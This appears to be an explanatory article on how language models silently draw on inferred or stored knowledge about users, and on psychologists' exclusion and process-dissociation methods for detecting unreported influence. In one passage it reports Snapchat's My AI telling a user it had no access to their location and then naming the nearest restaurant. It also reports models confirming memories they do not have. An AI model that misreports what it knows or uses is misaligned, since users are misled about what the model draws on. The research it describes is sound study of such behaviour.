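# Detecting when a language model silently draws on knowledge it was never asked to use

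## What does it mean for a model to use knowledge nobody asked it to use?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. Any part of the text it receives can affect its answer. That text usually includes more than the question, such as earlier turns of the conversation, the user's spelling and phrasing, and sometimes an email address or a file of facts about the user. So an answer can depend on who is asking even when that is irrelevant to the question, and the answer may not show it.

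Suppose a user asks a model for help fitting homework around a weekend job, complains about a curfew, and asks how to talk a parent into a later one. The user then asks for five films, and the model suggests mostly high-school comedies. When the same request follows a neutral chat about storing bread and descaling a kettle, the model suggests a courtroom drama, a thriller and a few classics. The model explains neither list. It seems to have inferred that the first user is a teenager and chosen films accordingly, but the two lists alone are not enough to establish that.

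The suspicion here is of silent influence, which occurs when knowledge the request did not call for changes a response and the response does not mention it. The homework and the curfew are cues, the parts of the input that carry the information about age. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) names one common route, implicit personalization, in which a model infers a user's background from how they phrase a question and tailors the response to that background. The paper gives the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom a football is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white kind. Implicit personalization need not be silent, since the answer could mention the spelling.

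Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built conversations much like the film example. A simulated user chatted with the model for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, including hobbies stereotypically associated with one group, such as clothing design. The researchers then asked the model about the user directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, such as by requesting books or movies that represent people from the user's background. A plain request for five films is a stricter case because, unlike that indirect request, it doesn't ask the model to use the user's background.

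### Holding, using and reporting

The film list is a case of silent influence only if three things are true: the model holds the knowledge that the user is probably a teenager, that knowledge changes the list, and the model doesn't report the knowledge in its answer or in any reasoning it writes beforehand. Each of these needs its own evidence. Asking the model directly or examining its internal state gives evidence about whether it holds the knowledge. Comparing lists produced with and without the cues gives evidence about whether the knowledge affects the answer. Only the model's own text can show whether it reports the knowledge.

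| Holds it | Changes the answer | Reports it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A user once described their camera and now asks which flash to buy. The answer names the camera and recommends a flash that fits. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The film list shifts towards a teenager's presumed taste, with no mention of age. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A vegetarian asks for tomorrow's weather and gets the ordinary forecast. Asked later about diet, the chatbot answers "vegetarian". |
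| Yes | No | No | A model picks up from the spelling that a user is British. The user asks for 17 times 23 and gets 391, like everyone else. |
| No | No | Yes | A chatbot with no information about the user presents its standard film list as "picked for you". |
| No | No | No | A new user with no telling habits of speech asks for five films and gets the standard list. |

The table has no row for knowledge that changes an answer without the model holding it, because that would be a contradiction. A cue can still change an answer without the model using any knowledge of the user. For example, when a user mentions homework, the school-related words alone may move school films up the list, whoever typed them.

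Failing to report also comes in degrees. A list of films without an explanation is hardly a denial, and most people who recommend films don't give their reasons either. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, went further. Fortune (2023) reported that it answered questions about location by saying it had no access to it. In widely viewed screenshots, it gave a user this answer and then said exactly where to find the nearest McDonald's. It had been instructed not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. Snap wrote in *An Explainer* (2023) that My AI could see a location only if the user had already granted Snapchat permission, and that the company had updated the chatbot to be clearer about this. A request for the nearest restaurant calls for a location, so this was not silent influence, but the chatbot's behaviour did show that it had access it had denied having. In people, psychologists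 call this kind of gap between report and behaviour a dissociation. They also look for unreported knowledge by telling people to leave it out of their answers.

Models can also make the opposite false report, claiming to remember something they have no record of. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would confirm "memories" of a user that were not in their memory store. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 68 out of 100 for resisting this when it had no memory system, and between 22 and 27 when it had one.

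"Knowledge" and "awareness" describe functions here. A model knows a user's age if its input or internal state contains information about age in a form that can alter what it writes. The model is aware of that knowledge if it can state it under suitable conditions. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, likewise use "user awareness" to mean a capacity to infer who the user is and act on the inference. None of this implies that a model is conscious or has experiences. Simply asking the model is not enough, because, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out, conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from a made-up account.

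### What happens inside a language model

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before a model processes it. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is from all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The tokens available to the model at any moment are its context. Once an email address or a remembered fact is in the context, every later token can depend on it.

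Between input and output, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes, for every token, a long list of numbers called activations, mixing in information from the tokens before it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model with 5,120 activations for each token at each layer. A person can't tell what these numbers represent by looking at them, but if a model forms a guess about its user without writing it down, that guess has to be in the activations. Chen and colleagues call the model's picture of the person it is answering its "user model".

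Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text token by token, as it does the answer. The text does not directly record the model's activations, so a trait can affect the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. Outsiders also cannot always read the full text. For Claude Sonnet, Zhong and colleagues had only summaries.

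A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the user's age group, from the model's activations. If it works on conversations outside its training set, the activations carry information about that property.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and check whether its answer changes. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they pushed its user model towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

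### Where the knowledge comes from

Some of the knowledge a model uses unasked is a guess from the user's style and topic, such as the spelling of "color", and the guess can be wrong. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that turns activations into English descriptions. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers acknowledge that the tool sometimes invents details, but here it led them to a fault they could check in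 the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not.

Guesses also rely on stereotypes. On *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models infer preferences from subtle hints, frontier models reached 48.9% accuracy when a preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against a stereotype. Apparent knowledge of a user may therefore be a generalization about a group. In the film example, the model may be relying only on the generalization that people with curfews are mostly teenagers.

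Software puts other knowledge in the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inserts a logged-in user's account email address, according to Zhong and colleagues. A model working on someone's computer can also come across a name in settings or personal files. The user may never have typed either into the chat.

Chatbots also carry notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a redesign of the feature in 2026, the original version relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats without users explicitly asking.

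Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined what these notes contain and who asks for them. Eighty people, nearly all in Europe and the United States, used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. They searched the user's message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory", and detected no request for 96% of the entries (all but 84). That fits poorly with OpenAI's references to strong cues, although the company's documentation did warn that ChatGPT might save useful details unasked.

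The 96% may be a little high, because a search for set phrases misses requests worded differently, but it is unlikely to be far off. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and still found no explicit command behind more than 95% of entries.

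Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the 2,050 entries had psychological content, meaning they described a mental state such as a desire, intention, emotion or belief. Of these psychological entries, 73% expressed desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% expressed emotions, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions and another's loneliness despite having friends and family. GPT-4o classified the entries, and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on a sample. Most entries stayed close to what the user had written, but a few went beyond it. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored the fact that the user likes Nirvana.

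These figures show that ChatGPT stores a good deal of knowledge that nobody told it to keep, but they don't measure how often a stored entry changes an answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a "memory sources" feature that now gives users some view of this by showing which information ChatGPT used to personalize an answer. The feature can't show a guess that the model makes from spelling in the current chat, because that guess leaves no stored entry.

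### Wanted and irrelevant personalization

Users often want a model to use knowledge they didn't ask it to use. A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should not have to mention their diet every time. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore. The request calls for personalization, and the reply makes it visible by first listing the constraints it will plan around, including wildlife photography and strong air conditioning.

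Using a trait becomes a problem when it has no bearing on the request. Hu and colleagues count it as a fault when a model puts a user's attributes into a response to a query that does not call for personalization. On questions well outside the user's recorded interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 for avoiding this when it had no memory system, and between 38 and 78 when it had one. Their automatic scorer checks the text of an answer for unnecessary personalization, so it would find little in the film list, where every title is a reasonable suggestion and no sentence refers to the user.

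Somebody has to decide what counts as irrelevant, and people do not fully agree. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had GPT-4.1 generate pairs of a user preference and a request. Human annotators then checked whether the model should ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. For example, a taste for music with a strong rhythm is irrelevant to what will help someone fall asleep. Even on these checked examples, when the agreed label was "ignore", people who had not seen the label chose it only 86% of the time. Four models from 2024 and 2025 chose it between 6% and 38% of the time. The test was multiple choice, so it measures how well models judge relevance and only indirectly how they answer.

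Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, let users decide whether a model should consider their identity. Someone who adds "keep in mind, I am Black" to a request for recommendations has invited the model to consider race. A student who mentions volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities has not, and a model that tailors its list of universities to the student's presumed race risks stereotyping. *Tailored to you* (2026) draws a similar distinction between attributes a user states and attributes a model infers, and calls adjusting to inferred attributes "second-order personalising". A rule based on what the user asked for is easy to apply, but it forbids some inferences that users would welcome, since few people want to state their nationality before asking about football.

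Jin and colleagues prefer to judge case by case. They ask whether the tailored answer does more good than the plain one, whether using the trait breaks a law, and whether informed people would accept the practice. They find it acceptable to adapt to American English, but not to vary educational help with a user's social class. Their verdict is mixed on agreeing with a user who believes misinformation, which pleases the user but harms everyone else. The film request is closer to the American English case than to the other two, though less clear. A friend would take a viewer's age into account, and some teenagers would welcome that, while others would want the list an adult gets.

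In practice, the developer decides first. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to never letting personalization in its own products override any principle above the "guideline" level. Users can then adjust the result through ChatGPT's memory summary, where they can correct what ChatGPT has stored and set which topics it should bring up and when.

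## How have psychologists shown that people use knowledge they do not report?

Psychologists have long faced the problem raised by the film list, because people's behaviour often depends on something they don't mention. Their oldest approach is to look for mismatches between what people do and what they report. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, trace it to 1884, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow ran an experiment on themselves. They judged which of two nearly equal pressures on their fingertips was heavier, then rated their confidence. They did better than chance even on judgements they considered pure guesses.

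Later experiments compare a direct and an indirect measure of the same knowledge. Suppose people read a list of words that includes "water". In a direct measure, experimenters ask for the knowledge itself, for example by telling people to recall the list. In an indirect measure, they ask for something else and look for the knowledge's effect on the answer. The standard indirect measure in memory research is word-stem completion, in which people see "wat–" and give the first word that comes to mind. If they answer "water" more often than they would have without reading it, reading it has changed their answers.

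A dissociation is a result in which the indirect measure shows an effect and the direct measure shows less or none. *In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Toth and Begg, 1997) notes, for example, that patients with amnesia often can't remember the words they studied when a test asks for them, yet they complete word stems with those words more often than chance would predict. The raised completion rate means that the words left a trace that affects behaviour. The failed recall suggests that the patients can't report that trace, but this inference is weaker because people can fail a recall test for other reasons, such as its difficulty.

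People can also know something and fail to notice that it influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

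The shoppers could see which pair was on the right, whereas the amnesic patients couldn't recall the words. A model might likewise be unable to state the user's age, or it might state the age correctly when asked but leave it out of its reasons for choosing the films. The evidence that position mattered to the shoppers is the skew across all 52 of them, since any one shopper might have picked the right-hand pair of stockings at random.

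### Why two separate tests are not enough

In 1990, Forster and colleagues flashed a word such as "elastic" between two words that stayed on the screen longer, then showed the stem "ela–". People completed the stem as "elastic" more often when that word had been flashed than when a word that didn't fit had been, although they said they were unaware of the flashed word. Debner and Jacoby point out that anyone who did glimpse "elastic" would also be more likely to answer with it, so conscious perception alone could explain the result.

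Direct tests have the opposite fault, because they can count a guess as a conscious memory. Someone who can't recall a word may guess, and the word they read earlier may be the first to come to mind. Payne (2008), in *What Mistakes Disclose*, describes both problems as failures of the assumption that tests are "process-pure", meaning that each test measures a single mental process.

Payne adds that direct and indirect tests usually differ in many other ways. A direct test of racial attitudes typically has people read sentences about policies and mark their views on a numerical scale, while an indirect test typically times how fast they classify words after seeing a face. If the results disagree, any of these differences could be the reason. The same problem would arise in comparing a chatbot's answer to "How old am I?" with its response to a request for five films.

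### Telling people to leave a word out

Larry Jacoby designed a task in which conscious and unconscious knowledge favor opposite answers. Payne describes an early version from 1989, in which Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names, none of them famous. The same people then had to pick out famous names from a larger set, knowing that nobody on the first list was famous. Anyone who remembered reading a name could therefore reject it, but someone who had forgotten might still find the name familiar and mistake that familiarity for fame. A day later, people called the names they had read famous more often than new ones. Consciously remembering the list would have prevented this error, so conscious memory can't explain it.

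An exclusion instruction applies the same idea by telling people to answer without using a given piece of knowledge. In their first experiment, Debner and Jacoby analysed the answers of 20 students, who went through these steps on each trial:

1. A word appeared on the screen for 50 milliseconds.
2. The target word, such as "scalp", replaced it for either 50 or 500 milliseconds.
3. A third word appeared in the same place for half a second. The words before and after the target acted as masks, which made it harder to see.
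4. After a blank half-second, the stem "sca–" appeared, and the student had to complete it with a five-letter word.

In one block of trials, the students had to avoid any word that had just flashed up and complete the stem with a different one. If none of the flashed words fitted, they were to answer with the first suitable word that came to mind. In another block, they had to use a flashed word if one fitted. Every stem had at least two possible completions. On some trials the target did not fit the stem, as when "fatal" came before "sca–". Students gave the designated answer ("scalp" in this example) on 34% of such trials, which served as the baseline.

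Students who were told to avoid the target word gave it only 10% of the time when they had seen it for 500 milliseconds, so they understood the instruction and could follow it. When they had seen it for 50 milliseconds, they gave it 50% of the time. This is an exclusion failure, in which knowledge shapes an answer despite an instruction to leave it out. Seeing the word consciously would have pushed the rate below 34%, so conscious perception can't explain the 50% rate.

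The other block shows how a direct test can mislead. When students were told to use the 50-millisecond word, they gave it 63% of the time. Subtracting the 34% baseline would suggest that they consciously saw 29% of the words. But if they had, and nothing else had influenced them, they should have given the word less often than the baseline when told to exclude it.

Distraction has a similar effect to a short exposure. In Debner and Jacoby's third experiment, the forbidden word appeared for 100 milliseconds with a digit on either side, as in "4 scalp 5". Students who had to add the digits gave the forbidden word 60% of the time, against a baseline of 32%. When they could focus on the word alone, they gave it only 16% of the time.

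Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995) used the exclusion task on its own, briefly showing people a target word and telling them to complete its stem with any other word. In *Parallels between Perception without Attention and Perception without Awareness*, Merikle and Joordens (1997) assume that people must consciously perceive a word before they can deliberately avoid it. On this assumption, if people complete the stem with the target less often than the baseline rate, conscious perception was more common than unconscious perception. If they use the target more often than the baseline rate, unconscious perception was more common. Researchers therefore no longer have to find an exposure too short for conscious perception but long enough for unconscious perception. Debner and Jacoby doubt that many earlier experiments managed this, because the right exposure varies between people and changes with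 practice.

Merikle and Joordens found a similar reversal in a task with no exclusion instruction. Thirty-two students saw the word RED or GREEN in grey letters and then identified the colour of a row of symbols. The word named the wrong colour on 75% of trials, so the best strategy was to expect the other colour. When a mask followed 167 milliseconds after the word appeared, students were faster on the mismatched trials, which suggests they used the strategy. When the mask followed after only 33 milliseconds, they were faster when word and colour matched, so the word still influenced them even though they could not use it deliberately.

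### The process dissociation equations

The exclusion rate shows that an unconscious influence exists but understates its size, because people withhold the words they see. In 1991 Jacoby introduced a correction called process dissociation, which adds an inclusion condition, where people try to use the word. Let C be the probability that a person consciously knows the word and can therefore control whether to give it, and let A be the probability that the word comes to mind automatically, whatever the person intends.

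In the inclusion condition, people give the word if they consciously know it. They also give it if they don't consciously know it (probability 1 − C) but it comes to mind anyway. The inclusion rate, I, is therefore:

I = C + A(1 − C)

In the exclusion condition, people withhold the word if they consciously know it. They give it only if they don't know it and it comes to mind anyway, so the exclusion rate, E, is:

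E = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the shared term, and dividing E by (1 − C) then gives A:

C = I − E

A = E / (1 − C)

The derivation assumes that conscious knowledge gives full control, so people who know the word always give it under inclusion and always withhold it under exclusion. Otherwise, C would not drop out of the second equation. If people who knew the word failed to follow the exclusion instruction and gave it anyway, their responses would be mistaken for automatic influence.

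The automatic influence must also be equally strong in both conditions, or the shared term would not cancel. The influence might differ if people paid less attention to words they expected to have to avoid. Debner and Jacoby guarded against this in their fourth experiment by giving the instruction through the colour of the stem, green for inclusion and red for exclusion, so students did not know which instruction applied until the word had disappeared.

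Multiplying A by (1 − C) requires the two influences to be statistically independent, so that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person consciously remembers it. Suppose a person consciously remembers 40 of 100 words and would produce 50 automatically. Under independence, 30 of those 50 are among the 60 forgotten words, so E is 0.30, and dividing by 0.60 gives the correct value of 0.50 for A. But if all 40 remembered words are among the 50, only 10 of the forgotten words would come to mind automatically. E falls to 0.10, and the formula gives 0.17 for A. C is 0.40 either way, because the subtraction used to calculate it doesn't depend on independence. Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, argue that such violations can create dissociations that aren't real, while Jacoby, Toth and Begg consider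 the likely effect trivial.

A also includes lucky guesses, since people sometimes complete a stem with the target without having seen it. Debner and Jacoby assume that the word's influence adds to this baseline rate of guesses, so subtracting the baseline from A isolates that influence.

Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas (1993), in *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory*, applied the equations to memory for a list of words. People read some words with full attention and others while monitoring a series of digits, then completed word stems under both instructions. The estimates correspond to an inclusion rate of about 0.60 and an exclusion rate of about 0.35 after full attention, so C is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 and A is 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47. After divided attention, people gave the old words at a rate of about 0.46 whether they were trying to use them or avoid them, so C is zero and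 A is 0.46.

| Experiment and condition | Inclusion (I) | Exclusion (E) | C = I − E | A = E / (1 − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas, full attention | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Same experiment, divided attention | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Debner and Jacoby, fourth experiment, full attention | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Same experiment, divided attention | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

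According to the equations, distraction hardly changed the automatic influence of the list. The exclusion rate rose from 0.35 to 0.46 because distracted readers had no conscious memory to counteract that influence. Someone looking only at the exclusion rates would wrongly conclude that the influence had grown stronger. Debner and Jacoby found the same pattern with flashed words. Their estimates of A, 0.50 and 0.51, differ slightly from those in the table because they calculated A for each student and then averaged.

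Debner and Jacoby acknowledge that it looks circular to support the independence of C and A with equations that assume it. They reply that they had reason to expect beforehand that distraction would reduce C and leave A unchanged, and that they found this in three experiments. If the two influences were closely tied, a change that reduced C so sharply would probably have changed A too.

The method also fails when people perform perfectly. In the first experiment, 6 of the 20 students gave every 500-millisecond word under inclusion and none under exclusion. Their C was 1, so the formula for A divided zero by zero, and Debner and Jacoby had to leave them out of the estimates.

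### Sequences, weapons and names

The same method can test whether people have learned a pattern they can't describe. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2001), in *Can sequence learning be implicit?*, had people press one of four keys to match the position of a target on a screen. The positions followed a repeating 12-step sequence, which participants were not told about. In one group, the next target appeared 250 milliseconds after each key press. In the other, it appeared immediately, leaving no time to prepare. Both groups came to respond faster to the sequence than to a different one, so both had learned something about it.

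Participants then pressed keys of their own choosing, first trying to reproduce the sequence and later trying to avoid it. Random pressing would match about a third of the sequence's three-step fragments. People who had trained without a pause still exceeded that level when trying to avoid the sequence, and they could not tell its fragments from new ones in a recognition test. Curran (2001), in *Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition*, called the evidence compelling. Stefaniak, Willems and colleagues (2008) note that Wilkinson and Shanks failed to replicate the result in 2004, which makes the evidence less secure.

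Payne extended the equations from memory to racial stereotypes in a 2001 experiment. The experiment followed the death of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man whom New York police officers shot after mistaking his wallet for a gun. Participants saw a Black or a white man's face, followed at once by a brief image of a gun or a hand tool, and had to identify the object. They received no exclusion instruction, because the stereotype and the correct answer already agree when a gun follows a Black face and conflict when a tool does. C is therefore the rate of "gun" answers to guns minus the rate of "gun" answers to tools, and A is the tendency to answer "gun" when the person cannot identify the object.

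To see how this separates bias from difficulty telling the objects apart, suppose that people answer "gun" for 80% of guns and 30% of tools after Black faces, and for 75% of guns and 25% of tools after white faces. C is 0.50 in both cases, so people distinguish the objects equally well, but A is 0.60 after Black faces and 0.50 after white ones. In the real results, participants also mistook tools for guns more often after Black faces, and the faces affected A but not C. Pressure to answer quickly sharply reduced C but did not affect A. In a dissertation on the task, Laukenmann describes the bias as reliably replicated, although researchers still debate what produces it.

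*Best laid plans* (2002), a follow-up with the same kind of task, reports that drawing people's attention to race increased the automatic bias, whether they intended to use race or avoid it. An exclusion instruction has to name what it excludes, so it may strengthen the influence it is meant to remove, which would violate an assumption of the equations.

The weapon task shows that the bias is hard to control, but it provides little evidence about whether people could report it. Payne warns that lack of control and lack of awareness need not go together, and writes that researchers know little about how this bias relates to awareness. Someone might notice that a stereotype is influencing them and still answer too fast to resist it.

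A 2004 study by Payne, Jacoby and Lambert gives better evidence about awareness. People learned a job for each of a series of names, some typical of Black Americans and some of white Americans. The jobs included basketball player and politician, and only some of the pairings fitted a stereotype. When people later tried to recall the jobs, their errors leaned towards the stereotypes, which the researchers used the equations to trace to automatic influence. This influence was just as strong when people felt completely sure of an answer as when they felt they were guessing. The researchers then let some people pass whenever they didn't know the answer, but the answers these people gave were as biased as those of people who had to respond every time.

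## Why do psychologists still dispute that evidence?

The study of names and jobs relied on people to judge when they were guessing. Critics doubt that such judgements show what people know. Much of the dispute therefore concerns the awareness criterion, the rule for deciding whether a person reports the knowledge. Critics also question the statistics behind many dissociations and the assumptions behind the exclusion task.

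### What should a test of awareness measure?

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two conditions for showing that learning is unconscious. The information criterion requires experimenters to ask about the same knowledge that changes the behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires a test that picks up all the relevant conscious knowledge.

They argue that a well-known experiment from 1987 meets neither condition. Lewicki and colleagues had people press a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target digit. Trials came in sets of seven. The target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined where it would appear among 36 digits on trial 7. Across 4,608 of these seventh trials, people became faster, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule. Yet nobody could state a rule or identify the four trials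 that mattered.

But people did not need the whole rule to speed up. If the target was in quarter A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who noticed this could have responded faster and described the pattern, but Lewicki and colleagues gave credit only for a complete sequence. They also asked people to recall the sequences without the screen and keys that might have jogged their memory. Recall is a fairly weak test, since Nelson found in 1978 that recognition tests detect items people fail to recall, while recall does not detect items they fail to recognize.

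Experiments can meet both conditions. In 1992 Lovibond showed people two pictures, one of which came before an electric shock, and had them move a pointer continuously to show how strongly they expected a shock. Some people gave no sign of expecting it more after one picture than the other, and their skin responses did not differ between the pictures either. A stronger skin response to the picture that came before the shock would have been good evidence of unconscious learning in these people.

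In 1988 Reingold and Merikle set out what a direct measure must do for a score of zero to prove a lack of awareness. It must be exhaustive, meaning that it responds to all the relevant conscious knowledge, because any knowledge it misses could produce the indirect effect. Ideally it is also exclusive, meaning that it responds only to conscious knowledge. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an unconscious influence for awareness, as when a forgotten word comes to mind as a guess in a recall test. The two requirements conflict, because pressing people to guess makes a test more exhaustive but less exclusive.

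Reingold and Merikle proposed a way around this, which Shanks and St. John call new and interesting. Researchers give people two tests that differ only in their instructions, which ask about a property in one test and don't mention it in the other. If answers reflect the property more when it isn't mentioned, conscious knowledge is a poor explanation, because people have more reason to use what they consciously know when they are asked for it.

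*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) expanded the criteria for a test of awareness to four: it should be relevant, immediate, sensitive and reliable. For each criterion, the paper describes well-known studies that fail to meet it.

Newell and Shanks's example of an irrelevant question comes from the stocking experiment, in which researchers asked shoppers whether position had affected their choice. Shoppers usually examined the pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the previous one and preferred the newer pair when it seemed no worse, they would end up choosing the last pair on the right, because the stockings were identical. They would then be correct to say that they chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously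 influenced that person. However, nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way, so this explanation is also unproven.

A delay before questioning weakens the evidence from a 2003 study by Evans and colleagues, in which people learned to predict job candidates' suitability from ability tests. They rated how relevant each test was only after making another 40 predictions without feedback. They also did three versions of the task in one session, all with tests labelled A to F, so they may have forgotten or confused what they had known. But questioning people earlier can make them more aware of what they are learning. When Baeyens and colleagues questioned people while they were learning which pictures went together, the share of pairings they seemed aware of rose from 18% to 77%, because the questions directed their attention to the pairings.

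An insensitive test can make people look much less aware than they are. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks in a gambling task. Two decks paid $100 a card but lost money overall, while the other two paid $50 and made money. The researchers periodically asked open questions, such as "tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and concluded that people favoured the good decks before they knew which ones were good. Newell and Shanks point out that this early preference was not statistically significant. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked specific questions instead, such as how people would rate each deck numerically. By the 20th card, 80% of people gave their highest rating to a good deck, whereas with the open questions nobody had shown even a hunch before the 30th.

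Newell and Shanks call a test unreliable if its results depend on things that don't affect the behaviour. In 2007 Persaud and colleagues had players of the same game bet £10 or £20 on each card, reasoning that people who knew they had chosen well would bet more. Players favoured the good decks from about the 40th card but bet more on them only from about the 70th. However, someone who dislikes losing money may bet low even when they know the deck is good. When Konstantinidis and Shanks removed this motive in 2013, bets closely matched choices.

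Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Their examples show that many studies used poor tests of awareness. A better test found that people were aware in some cases, such as the gambling task, but in the others people may have been unaware.

### Subjective and objective thresholds

Researchers also disagree about whether to rely on what people report or on how well they perform. A stimulus is below a person's subjective threshold if they say that they did not see it or were only guessing. It is below their objective threshold if they do no better than chance when forced to choose between alternatives. Peirce and Jastrow's judgements of pressure felt like guesses but were right more often than chance, so the stimuli fell between the two thresholds.

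The subjective threshold makes unconscious influence easier to find, but it depends on how people use words such as "see" and "guess". A cautious person may deny seeing something that they half saw. The objective threshold avoids this problem but risks counting an unconscious influence as awareness, because a forced guess can be correct without conscious knowledge.

Stockart and 31 co-authors recently published a set of recommendations, and 94% of the group agreed that studies should use both kinds of measure. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, also favour both but argue that no single measure captures everything a person sees. They cite an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which a longer interval between a briefly shown shape and the mask made people better at identifying the shape but weakened some of the visual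 impressions they reported. So "unaware" has no clear meaning unless researchers say what people were unaware of and how they tested it.

### When a test finds no awareness

Many claims of unconscious learning depend on a direct test whose result does not differ significantly from chance. Such a result can mean that people know nothing, or that the test was too small to detect what they know.

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this problem in 73 studies of one task, contextual cuing. People search for a letter T among L shapes and gradually get faster at finding it in arrangements that repeat than in new ones. Afterwards, researchers typically ask them to pick out the repeated arrangements or to guess where a missing T would be.

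Of the 181 analyses of awareness tests, 78.5% had non-significant results, which researchers usually took to mean that the learning was unconscious. But if nobody had been aware, only about 5% of results should have been significant by chance, and 21.5% were. For the 96 analyses with enough detail, Vadillo and colleagues calculated an average score 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The average was still 0.16 after they removed every individually significant result. Journals' preference for significant findings probably doesn't explain this, because tests with more trials detected awareness more often. Selective publication of chance results should have produced more positive findings among the smaller tests.

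Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, puts the average statistical power of these tests at about 0.2, so a typical test would miss the effect four times out of five. The pooled result is strong evidence that people in these studies had some awareness on average, but weaker evidence that this awareness made them faster, because a person could recognize a few arrangements and still have learned others unconsciously.

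An average can also hide awareness. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (2026) points out that a group can score at chance even when half its members are aware, if the other half score below chance. A study of unconscious influence needs to show that the people it tested were unaware, but the usual tests estimate the average of a wider population.

### Picking out the unaware people afterwards

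Shanks used a simulation to show why, when a group shows some awareness overall, researchers can't solve the problem by analysing only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test.

The simulation gave each of 200 imaginary people a single amount of knowledge. That amount determined their scores on both an indirect measure and an awareness test, with separate random error added to each score. None of the knowledge was unconscious. The average indirect effect was 101, where zero meant no effect. Shanks then selected everyone whose awareness score was zero or less, and their average indirect effect was still 64. A researcher with these results would have reported a strong unconscious influence.

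The explanation is regression to the mean. Many of the selected people did have some knowledge, but random error had pushed their awareness scores down. The error in their indirect scores was separate and averaged out, so the indirect measure revealed knowledge that the awareness test had hidden. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the expected indirect score of a selected group is:

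indirect score = r × awareness score

Here r is the correlation between the two measures. In the simulation r was 0.28, so people whose awareness was 1.3 standard deviations below average should have had an indirect effect only 0.36 standard deviations below average. If the awareness test were worthless, like a coin toss, r would be zero and the "unaware" people would show the full average effect.

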